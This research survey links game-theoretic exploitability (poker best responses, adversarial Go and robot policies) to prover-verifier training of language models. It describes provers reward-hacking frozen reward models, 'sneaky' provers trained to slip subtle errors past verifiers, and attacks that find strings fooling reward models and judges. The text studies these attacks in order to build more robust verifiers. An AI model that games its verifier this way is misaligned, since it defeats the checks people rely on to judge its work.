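Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, calculated the first exact best responses to serious limit poker programs. The usual method visits every state of the game, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. They instead grouped states that look the same to an onlooker who can't see the private cards, treated equivalent suits as one, and split the work into 24,570 independent parts. Each calculation then took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

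The table shows programs from a 2010 competition. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mb/h) | Exploitability (mb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat the two Hyperborean programs, but a best response would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from either of them. PULPO was one of the most exploitable programs, yet it won a separate event that rewarded winning as much as possible from all the competitors. Tournament results have the same weakness as static accuracy, because nobody trained the opponents to find a particular program's flaws.

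Most of these programs had learned an approximate equilibrium of a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues tracked two such strategies during training. The strategies' exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even as it kept falling in the simplified game. Gao and colleagues saw a similar reversal in language models optimized against a frozen reward model.

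### A simple attack on no-limit programs

No-limit hold'em can have more than 10^160 decision points, so an exact calculation is impossible. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) instead uses a simple attack called local best response, which needs access to the program's strategy. The attack starts by treating all the private hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would take that action with that hand.

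The attack then chooses the most profitable action on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards. Let w be its chance of winning if the hand is played out, f the chance that the program folds to a raise, and c the cost of calling. The expected values are

call: w × pot − (1 − w) × c

raise by a: f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)]

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, calling costs 2, and the attack would win 40% of the time. Calling is then worth 2.8 big blinds on average. If the program would fold half the time to a raise of a further 10, and the attack would win 30% of the remaining hands, raising is worth 3.8. The attack therefore raises, and profits because the program folds too often.

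This attack plays legal poker, so its average winnings can't be greater than a best response's and are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. In the 2016 competition, less than 24 mb/h separated the best three programs in their matches against each other. Lisý and Bowling tested two of those three and two older programs, and found with 97.5% confidence that each was exploitable for more than 3,180 mb/h, which is more than four times what a program would lose by folding every hand.

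The size of the bound depended heavily on the details of the attack. Against Slumbot, one of the 2016 programs, the attack won 763 mb/h when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the start. It won 3,763 mb/h when it had to call in the first two rounds, which kept it from betting too much before it had enough information about Slumbot's cards.

Another test ran the attack against a program that distinguished every combination of cards but had computed its strategy for only a few bet sizes. The attack lost 536 mb/h when it used only those sizes, although a full best response with the same sizes would have won 90 mb/h. When the attack used other sizes, it won 2,403 mb/h. A developer who tested only the original sizes would have concluded that the program was safe.

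### Exploiting one opponent without losing to others

A best response can win heavily against its target and still be a bad strategy. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) studied this with seven limit poker programs. They typically observed 5 million hands of a program's play, recorded how often it took each action in each type of situation, and calculated a best response to the resulting model in a simplified game. Then they played each response against all seven programs and against an eighth, CFR5, which approximates equilibrium play.

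Each best response beat the program it targeted, but most lost on average to the other programs. The weakest program, A60, lost 93 mb/h to CFR5. The best responses to the other six programs had not learned to beat even this weak player. All six lost to A60, one of them by 557 mb/h.

To make the responses safer, Johanson and colleagues changed the game the responding player solves. With probability p, the opponent must follow its known strategy for the whole hand. Otherwise it can play in whatever way hurts the responding player most. The responding player can't see which case applies. Its equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. If p is 1, this is an ordinary best response, and if p is 0, an ordinary equilibrium strategy.

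Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect of p. Suppose the known opponent always plays rock, a win scores 1 point, and a loss scores −1.

| p | Restricted Nash response | Average gain against rock | Average loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

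The middle strategy achieves two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. Switching at random between the first and last strategies would achieve only one third of that possible gain with the same risk.

Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any p above 0, no equally safe strategy can do better against the known opponent. Suppose that a restricted Nash response wins u against the known strategy, and that its worst opponent holds it to ε less than the value of the game, v. In the modified game, it earns

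p × u + (1 − p) × (v − ε)

A strategy that was at least as safe and won more than u against the known opponent would earn more in the modified game than the restricted Nash response. But the restricted Nash response is by definition the responding player's best choice in that game, so no such strategy exists.

The poker experiments used a separate p for each target, chosen so that the response's own exploitability was about 100 mb/h in the simplified game. The table shows what each response won from its target and, on average, from the other seven programs.

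| Target | CFR5 against target | Best response against target | Best response against others | Restricted response against target | Restricted response against others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 |
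| S2298 | 17 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 |

The restricted responses gave up most of the possible winnings against the two weakest programs, but still won about six or seven times as much from them as CFR5 did. Against the three programs whose names begin with S, the restricted responses won almost as much as the best responses did, and slightly more against S1239. This is possible because the best response in a simplified game need not be the best one in the real game.

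S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 mb/h from S1239, about 30% less than S1239's own best response. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 mb/h from S1239, 6 mb/h less than the restricted response designed for S1239. A small change in the opponent can therefore reduce how much an exploit wins, but a weakness that both versions share can still be exploited.

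The researchers also built two adaptive players, one with four best responses and one with four restricted responses. Each player chose among its four strategies based on how well each strategy was doing during a match. Against two programs from outside the experiment, BluffBot and Monash, the player with restricted responses won more than a near-equilibrium program did, while the player with best responses did poorly. The method depends on a model of the opponent. Johanson and Bowling address how to build safe responses from incomplete or inaccurate information in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*.

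### Learning a best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb written for poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network that learns by playing against the frozen opponent, combined with a search that uses the opponent's own strategy to predict its moves. In small games, where they could compute an exact best response, the learned one usually won more than 95% as much.

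It won 1,259 mb/h against a reconstruction of Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling's attack won 763 mb/h when it could act freely from the first round and 3,763 mb/h when it waited two rounds, so a more general attacker isn't always stronger.

Timbers and colleagues then attacked two Go-playing versions of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught game program. The versions had learned to evaluate positions differently, and each searched with 800 simulations per move. The weaker version won only 23% of its games against the stronger one but was harder to exploit. The learned adversary won about 20% of its games against the weaker version and 40% against the stronger one.

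The researchers next trained an adversary in stages, increasing AlphaZero's search from 1 simulation to 800. They report an improved win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues, comparing this attack with their own on KataGo, give its win rate as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 visits. In either case, the first adversaries' results had greatly understated AlphaZero's weakness, and changing the training schedule was enough to reveal it.

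Another of their experiments shows that flaws of almost the same size can differ in how hard they are to find. In a very small poker game, they compared a player that always folds with an early approximation of equilibrium play. A best response gains almost the same amount against each (1 and 1.01 in the game's units), but the learner needed more training to exploit the second. Exploitability doesn't measure this difference in difficulty, but for a verifier, exposure measures part of it.

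### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found exploits in physical contests between simulated robots. In one game, a human-shaped runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker, rewarding it only for winning.

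The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Across the games tested, such adversaries trained for less than 3% as many time steps as their opponents.

To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from it by replacing those inputs with a typical starting position. With this change, the runner won 99% of its games against the new blocker but lost 78% against the normal blocker, up from 47%. The new blocker was therefore winning because of what the runner saw, rather than by blocking it. Unfamiliar behavior alone did not explain the result, since blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games.

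The rules of a game limited which exploits were possible. In a sumo contest, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position instead of lying down. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did.

Training the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to around 10%. But another adversarial blocker then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original runner. It used a different tactic, lying where the runner would trip over it. The retraining seems to have made the runner robust to the sight of a fallen blocker, but not to being tripped.

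### Recent measurements of exploitability

These frozen players mostly came from self-play or from solving a simplified game. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) asked which training methods leave players least exploitable. They wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability for five games with hidden information, including liar's dice and a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have millions of distinguishable situations, far more than the small poker games researchers often use.

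In more than 7,000 training runs, methods designed around game theory, including policy-space response oracles, did not outperform well-tuned general-purpose methods such as PPO, the reinforcement learning method on which GRPO is based. Earlier researchers had often dismissed PPO for such games because simple self-play can cycle through strategies that each beat only the one before. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that many earlier comparisons used poor settings, especially too little encouragement to randomize.

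Two papers also suggest that the training method matters. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method that lowered exploitability by more than 15% relative to every alternative tested, while using about 5% more computation. In *BluffJAX* (2026), the established method Deep CFR came close to perfect play in a tiny poker game but struggled in a slightly larger one. Both players can adapt in this kind of training, so these results don't show what a learner would do against an opponent that stays fixed throughout.

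Researchers still often judge players by their results against a few fixed opponents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this can reward a brittle player for exploiting one opponent's flaws, and uses exact best responses instead. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker player against a varied pool of weak opponents. It learned to exploit weak opponents outside the pool too, without doing worse against equilibrium play. That doesn't establish that the player is safe from exploitation. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium player but loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper.

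### How far does a verifier resemble an opponent?

In poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an attacker's winnings measure the damage to the opponent. But a prover and a verifier can both gain from a correct answer, so a rise in the prover's score doesn't by itself mean the verifier was harmed.

The safety guarantee of equilibrium play also depends on the game being zero-sum. In the earlier bluffing game, the verifier averages 1 point in equilibrium. Against the verifier's equilibrium strategy, a prover that always bluffs gets the same 2 points as an honest one. The verifier's exploitability, measured by the prover's gain, is therefore zero, even though the verifier's average falls to −2.33. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because even an optimal player may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. Researchers need to directly count the wrong answers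 a verifier accepts, which again requires an oracle.

A verifier also usually makes one judgment about a finished answer, while a poker or Go program makes a series of decisions. The prover therefore can't set up a mistake over many moves, but it can write almost everything the verifier reads, and a single mistake by the verifier may earn it the full reward. In Gleave's sumo games, adversaries did much worse with four-legged robots, whose joint positions gave them 15 numbers to manipulate, than with human-shaped robots, whose joint positions gave them 24. The robots differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that longer answers make a verifier easier to exploit.

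The blind runner is a closer parallel to a rule-based checker that reads only the final answer, because such a checker ignores most of what a prover could use to mislead it. Huang and colleagues' provers didn't exploit such a checker, although it rejected many correct answers. Both the runner and the checker took in less information, which made them harder to manipulate but worse at their ordinary tasks.

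Language models also differ from these game players in starting skill. The Go and robot adversaries began with no ability to play, and an exact best response in poker considers every option, including those a learner would be unlikely to try. A language model often starts with some correct answers that training can reinforce. Exploitability therefore limits how much a prover could gain but doesn't predict how much it will. Even in poker, the researchers who calculated exact best responses thought an opponent was unlikely to win the full amount without knowing the program's strategy in advance. Starting skill doesn't reliably prevent exploitation, though, since Huang and colleagues' prover could already solve many problems when it learned to submit a lone brace.

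The poker results can still help researchers decide how to test a trained prover. The best response to S1399 also worked on S1239, so rescoring answers with a verifier similar to the one used in training is a weak test, as it was with judges that shared a flaw. A failed attack on a verifier is also weak evidence that the verifier is robust until researchers have tried other starting points, training schedules and kinds of answer.

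Restricted Nash responses also suggest that training the prover part of the time against something other than the fixed verifier could limit exploitation. Egashira and colleagues did this with an exact checker. In poker, the other opponent is a player that responds to the learner's current strategy. Where no exact checker exists, the equivalent for a prover would be a verifier that keeps learning.

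## Does retraining the verifier in turn with the prover help?

In alternating training, the prover trains until it finds wrong answers that the verifier accepts, then the verifier trains to reject them, and a new round begins. If each round removed an exploit and introduced no new ones, eventually only correct answers would pass.

Alternating best responses doesn't always lead to progress, however. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players take turns switching to whatever beats the other's current choice. If the first player starts with rock, the second switches to paper, the first to scissors, the second to rock, and so on. Every switch wins the next game, but neither player improves, and the cycle can go on forever.

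A verifier could enter a similar cycle if it trained only on the latest exploit. It might learn to reject a lone brace, forget this while learning to reject bare claims of correctness, and then accept the brace again. Memory of earlier rounds can break the cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player responds to the tally of all the opponent's earlier choices, the share of each choice approaches one third, which is the equilibrium strategy.

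Rock-paper-scissors has only three choices, though, while a prover that writes text may have an almost unlimited supply of exploits. In Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to a new adversary after nine rounds of defense. Rock-paper-scissors also has no unbeatable choice, but a sound verifier may exist for some tasks, and the rounds could end if training found it.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models as prover and verifier in turn. They wanted solutions that people could check and a verifier that was hard to fool. A prover trained only to reach correct final answers became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several different ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling its correct solutions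 from its incorrect ones.

Their method adapts the verifier-first game of Anil and colleagues. One language model plays both provers, with a role chosen at random and stated in its prompt. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do. The verifier, usually a much smaller model, scores each solution. Training uses grade-school word problems with known answers, split evenly between the prover and the verifier.

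Each round starts by training the verifier to score correct solutions to a problem higher than incorrect ones. These solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The verifier then stays frozen while the prover trains against it. The next round starts again from the original versions of both models, so only the collected solutions carry over.

Keeping old solutions protects the verifier against the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Restarting the prover also makes the rounds easier to compare, because every sneaky prover begins with the same ability. If a later one takes longer to find an exploit, the verifier has probably become harder to fool.

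The reward that worked best depends on V′, a solution's score minus the average score for solutions to the same problem. If V′ is positive, the prover receives V′ for a solution that suits its role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the prover receives −1. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions with an average score of 0.5.

| Solution | Score | V′ | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
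|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very convincing | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, fairly convincing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses as much for an unconvincing correct solution as for an unconvincing wrong one, so it has to learn to be clear as well as correct.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first, giving a solution the verifier's score if its correctness matches the prover's role and −2 otherwise. Under this reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in the third round than in the first, and the number didn't start rising again until the fifth. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles and that the verifier learned to recognize style instead of errors. A very small classifier could easily tell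 the two roles apart throughout this training. Under the first reward, it could do so in the early rounds, but by the last round it did about as well as guessing.

### What changed over the rounds

In each round, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. This took longer in later rounds. But the two roles shared one set of weights, so training for the helpful role might have slowed the sneaky one's learning.

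To rule this out, the researchers froze the verifiers from five rounds and attacked them with new provers that had only the sneaky role or were rewarded only for a high score. These attackers also generally needed more steps against later verifiers. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute could be exploited in the first round, but no attack on its later versions succeeded within 8,000 steps. Two of the three kinds of attack kept working against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the last round.

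These results show that exploits became harder to find, but not that the verifiers became sound. Kirchner and colleagues say that their attacks were far from complete, and an attack that fails after 8,000 steps might succeed with longer training, as one did in Go.

The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. In an early solution to a problem about selling lemonade, it speculated about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. In a later problem, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The prover gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concluded that they needed four gallons instead of three and that each person owed $100 instead of $75. The rest of its working was sound.

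The helpful prover solved more problems in later rounds, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. The speed and accuracy results come from 15,983 judgments by 75 people, excluding four whose answers were no better than chance. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. The verifier had never trained on human judgments, so a solution that is clear to a small model may also tend to be clear to a person.

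Weaker evidence suggests that people also found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot. In a pilot study, ten people judged solutions from successive rounds in order over about a month. They got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but tiredness could have caused this. The researchers warn that the pilot may have been flawed, and they changed the design for the main study.

The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

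Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may have been unable to check the solutions at all, and that a prover that closely resembles its verifier may predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. They can't rule out poor settings as the cause, because they tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for only one size of verifier.

### When the verifier's score is the only reward

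In the two-role game, the prover's reward depends on both the verifier's score and the answer key. Kirchner and colleagues also tested the ordinary case, in which the reward depends only on the verifier's score. They call this experiment iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The prover had no assigned role, and each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. The researchers then collected solutions from every stage of the round, used the answer key to select equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, and added them to the verifier's training data. The verifier therefore trained on both the prover's correct solutions and the exploits that replaced them.

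They repeated this with verifiers that had between 0.01% and 100% of the prover's compute. The prover generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, although the verifier with 0.1% sometimes became easier to exploit. Verifiers with between 0.3% and 1% gained most from retraining. Among verifiers with up to 1%, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover stopped collapsing within 8,000 steps. The largest verifier, which was the same size as the prover, gained less.

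The gains didn't always carry over to other attacks. When the researchers attacked two of these verifiers with sneaky provers trained on the role-based rewards, later verifiers were sometimes harder to fool and sometimes not. People's ability to judge the solutions did not change significantly over three rounds, but that comparison also comes from the flawed pilot, so it doesn't rule out a benefit to human checkers.

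Reward models trained on preferences give similar results. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, asked whether repeated retraining fixes overoptimization, postpones it or leads to a cycle. They repeated a setup like Gao's for four rounds. In each round, the gold model chose between the latest prover's answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new reward model on those choices.

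Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, so the reward models were becoming more robust. With most methods, however, the improvement in the gold score slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method. Four rounds are too few to show whether it would eventually disappear.

The experiment also supports two of Kirchner's design choices. Reward models trained on the data from every round did much better than those trained on less of it, although training them took more compute each round. Restarting the prover from its original version was also more reliable than continuing with the latest one, which often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues note, however, that restarting limits how far the prover can improve over several rounds.

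### Avoiding the cost in accuracy

Kirchner's helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee put their accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. The gap may arise because the prover has to use the same text to work out an answer and to convince the verifier. A prover that is better at messy working than at clear explanation would then lose some accuracy.

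Kim and Lee divide the work between a solver and a translator. They first train the solver only for correctness and then freeze it. The translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that the verifier can check them. It must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong answer in its sneaky role. In the sneaky role, it is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier trains on translations from every round, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before.

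The solver and translator were based on Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school math problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary two-role game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the solver and the full system were, unsurprisingly, almost equally accurate. The translations generally became shorter and better organized, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check, which is the more important question. The sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, but this is only one comparison.

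The ordinary game also did much worse here than in Kirchner's experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the loss in performance. A fairer comparison would let the prover reason privately first.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier judges it. Hammond and Adam-Day also trained verifiers that could ask questions over several turns. The first task was to decide whether two small graphs (networks of points joined by lines) have the same structure. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover to find its counterpart in the other. If the prover repeatedly finds a suitable match, the graphs probably have the same structure.

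Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to answer almost perfectly. Those that could only read one message did not improve, because they couldn't ask questions. Verifiers with two provers didn't improve either, perhaps because questioning was harder to learn with more participants. The task suits questioning unusually well, so these results are little evidence of how useful questions are in other tasks.

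A harder task was to check whether a Python program met its written specification. For each programming problem, the researchers took two working solutions and used GPT-4o-mini to insert a subtle bug into one. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. After each of eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of both models on the conversations from all rounds so far.

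Every form of interaction gave a modest improvement over a verifier trained alone. The largest gain in accuracy, about 11%, came from letting the verifier question either one prover or two provers that could not communicate with each other. The version with two provers also had the fewest problems on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts.

Part of this advantage came from a weakness in how the solitary verifier was trained. The researchers kept only conversations that ended in a correct verdict, so a verifier that started out rejecting most programs saw few examples of acceptance and learned to reject even more. When they replaced some verdicts with the true label during training, the solitary verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive ones changed little. Interaction may therefore help less than it first appeared to. Adding true labels did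 reduce consistent mistakes under every form of interaction.

### Joint training in 2025

Several newer systems update the verifier as part of a larger training process. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *RL Tango* (2025) use math problems with known answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses written proofs, which a program can't grade by comparing final answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended requests.

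| System | When the verifier changes | Source of its labels | Did a new prover attack it in the main experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooper* | Every training step | A rule-based checker | No |
| *RL Tango* | After every three prover steps | The answer key | No |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | At the start of each iteration | Experts, later the verifier's own repeated checks | No |
| *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* | After each attack | Disagreement with a second reward model | Yes |

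*Cooper* combines two verifiers with different weaknesses. On a benchmark of math answers, 96% of the answers that the rule-based checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers. The other verifier, a reward model that sees the reference answer along with the solution, is more flexible but easier to exploit. The reward model therefore scores the prover's solutions, while the rule-based checker selects correct solutions for training the reward model. A language model alters each correct solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original higher.

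The table gives average accuracy on five sets of math problems. For the Qwen model, the averages in the untrained and frozen rows are calculated from the individual scores, because the averages printed in the paper (54.93% and 38.91%) do not match those scores.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
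| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Around step 120, the Qwen prover trained against the frozen reward model began to receive almost perfect rewards, and its accuracy collapsed. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. This is good evidence that updating prevented exploitation during the run. However, accuracy was only about half a percentage point higher than with the rule-based checker, so most of the benefit of updating came from avoiding a failure that did not occur with that checker.

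The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed during training, even though the frozen version failed and the updated one did not. Accuracy was 89.4% at the start and stayed within half a point of 89.7% afterwards. The wrong solutions used for updates were altered copies of correct ones, not exploits that the prover had found. Updating may have helped because constant small changes made any exploit unreliable before the prover could learn it, without making any single version of the reward model much harder to fool.

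In *RL Tango*, the verifier is a language model that judges every step of a solution before giving an overall verdict. It earns reward when the overall verdict agrees with the answer key. The prover earns reward for a correct final answer and for steps the verifier approves. With GRPO, provers trained this way averaged 46.1% accuracy on five sets of competition problems, compared with 37.0% for those rewarded for final answers alone.

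Fooling this verifier would add little to the prover's reward. In the GRPO experiments, the weight on the verifier's approval starts at 10% and falls to 0.1%, and the answer key contributes to the reward at every training step. Egashira and colleagues had found that an exact check every second training step was enough to prevent their worst collapse. The improvement in *RL Tango* is therefore evidence that feedback on individual steps of a solution can help a prover learn, but we can infer little from it about a verifier that has to provide the whole reward.

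A smaller experiment did compare a trained verifier with a frozen one. The task was to join the last letters of several words, so a program could check every step of a solution. With the frozen verifier, the prover made no progress for 20 training steps and ended with lower accuracy than a prover trained without a verifier. The prover trained jointly with its verifier did best of the three. The frozen verifier did harm because its judgments were inaccurate, even though the prover had not learned to exploit them.

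Training a verifier this way can fail too. Early in training, most of the prover's solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to reject everything. The researchers fixed this by giving correct solutions more weight.

### Labels without an answer key

Shao and colleagues began with proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier trained only to match these scores could give a flawed proof the right score while describing errors that weren't there. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the errors it described were real and justified the score. Adding this model's verdict to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's explanations, as rated by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

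As the prover improved, its proofs became harder for people to label, so the researchers began to run the verifier many times on each proof and use the second model to check any errors it reported. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough of the analyses with that score held up. If no analysis found a genuine error, the proof counted as correct. In the last two iterations, this procedure completely replaced human labeling. In spot checks, its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

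Repeated checking works well for errors that the verifier sometimes notices. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding an error, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never notices a certain kind of error, more analyses won't help. The procedure would label proofs with that kind of error as correct and train the next verifier to accept them.

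The prover also learns to assess its own proofs. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a prover that accurately describes the flaws can still earn 0.24, while one that calls the proof perfect earns nothing. But if the verifier wrongly gives the proof 1, a prover that also calls it perfect can earn the full reward. The reward therefore favors honest self-assessment only when the verifier catches the error.

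The strongest evidence that the prover learned real mathematics comes from outside this loop. Human experts graded its best proofs and found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. To get these results, the system generated many proofs and verified them repeatedly to choose and improve them. The verifier was therefore useful for finding correct proofs, but nobody had trained a prover specifically to find the verifier's remaining errors.

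### Attacking the verifier on purpose

Bukharin and colleagues do train such an attacker. It looks for responses that the target reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates poorly. If R₁ and R₂ are the two scores and R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses, the attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂

where λ is usually greater than 1. With λ = 2, a response that scores 1.5 and −2 earns 5.5, while one that scores 1.5 from both models earns −1.5. The attacker therefore has no reason to write responses that both models like.

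The method found responses that fooled three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters, more than 80% of the time. Some responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. After an attack, the researchers add about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response labeled as better, and train a new reward model from scratch.

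No person labels the bad examples, so the method depends on disagreement between the two reward models being a sign of poor quality. In a test with a gold reward model, this was true only for extreme cases. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacker's. An exploit that works on both reward models would produce no disagreement, so the attacker would not be rewarded for finding it.

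After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Ordinary provers could also train against the improved reward models for three times as many steps without showing reward hacking. This second test is more informative because those provers were rewarded for high scores, whether or not the reward models disagreed. It shows that retraining on one kind of attack gave some protection against another.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for a language model judge. Fine-tuning the judge on short strings that had fooled it prevented the collapses seen when provers trained against the original version. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that fooled the fine-tuned judges in up to 31% of cases.

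## Does training against many verifiers or opponents help?

When each rock-paper-scissors player responds only to the other's latest choice, the choices repeat in a cycle. The double oracle algorithm avoids this by keeping every strategy that either player has found. In each round, it computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. It then searches the full game for each player's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture and adds that response to the collection. It stops when neither player's best response does better than their equilibrium mixture.

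If both players start with only rock, the algorithm takes three rounds:

| Round | Strategies kept | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | Nothing gains | 0 |

Keeping the old strategies matters in the third round. If the players had discarded rock, they would have had only paper and scissors. Both would then always have played scissors, and the cycle would have continued.

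*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives rock-paper-scissors as an example of the worst case, in which the algorithm has to collect every strategy in the game. Exploitability in that example stays at 1 until the last round. In other games, the algorithm can finish without collecting every strategy. If rock-paper-scissors had a hundred further options that each lost to the usual three, none of them would ever be a best response, and the algorithm would still finish in three rounds. It must eventually finish in any finite two-player game, because each round either adds a new strategy or ends the search, but that guarantee means little for a prover that writes text.

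### Learned best responses

Lanctot and colleagues adapted double oracle to games that are too large for an exact search. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), uses reinforcement learning to train each new player against a random mixture of earlier, frozen opponents. If the mixture contains only the latest opponent, the players can again cycle through the same strategies. An equilibrium mixture may leave out some earlier opponents, and a player may not learn to handle opponents it never meets. The researchers therefore gave every earlier opponent a minimum probability.

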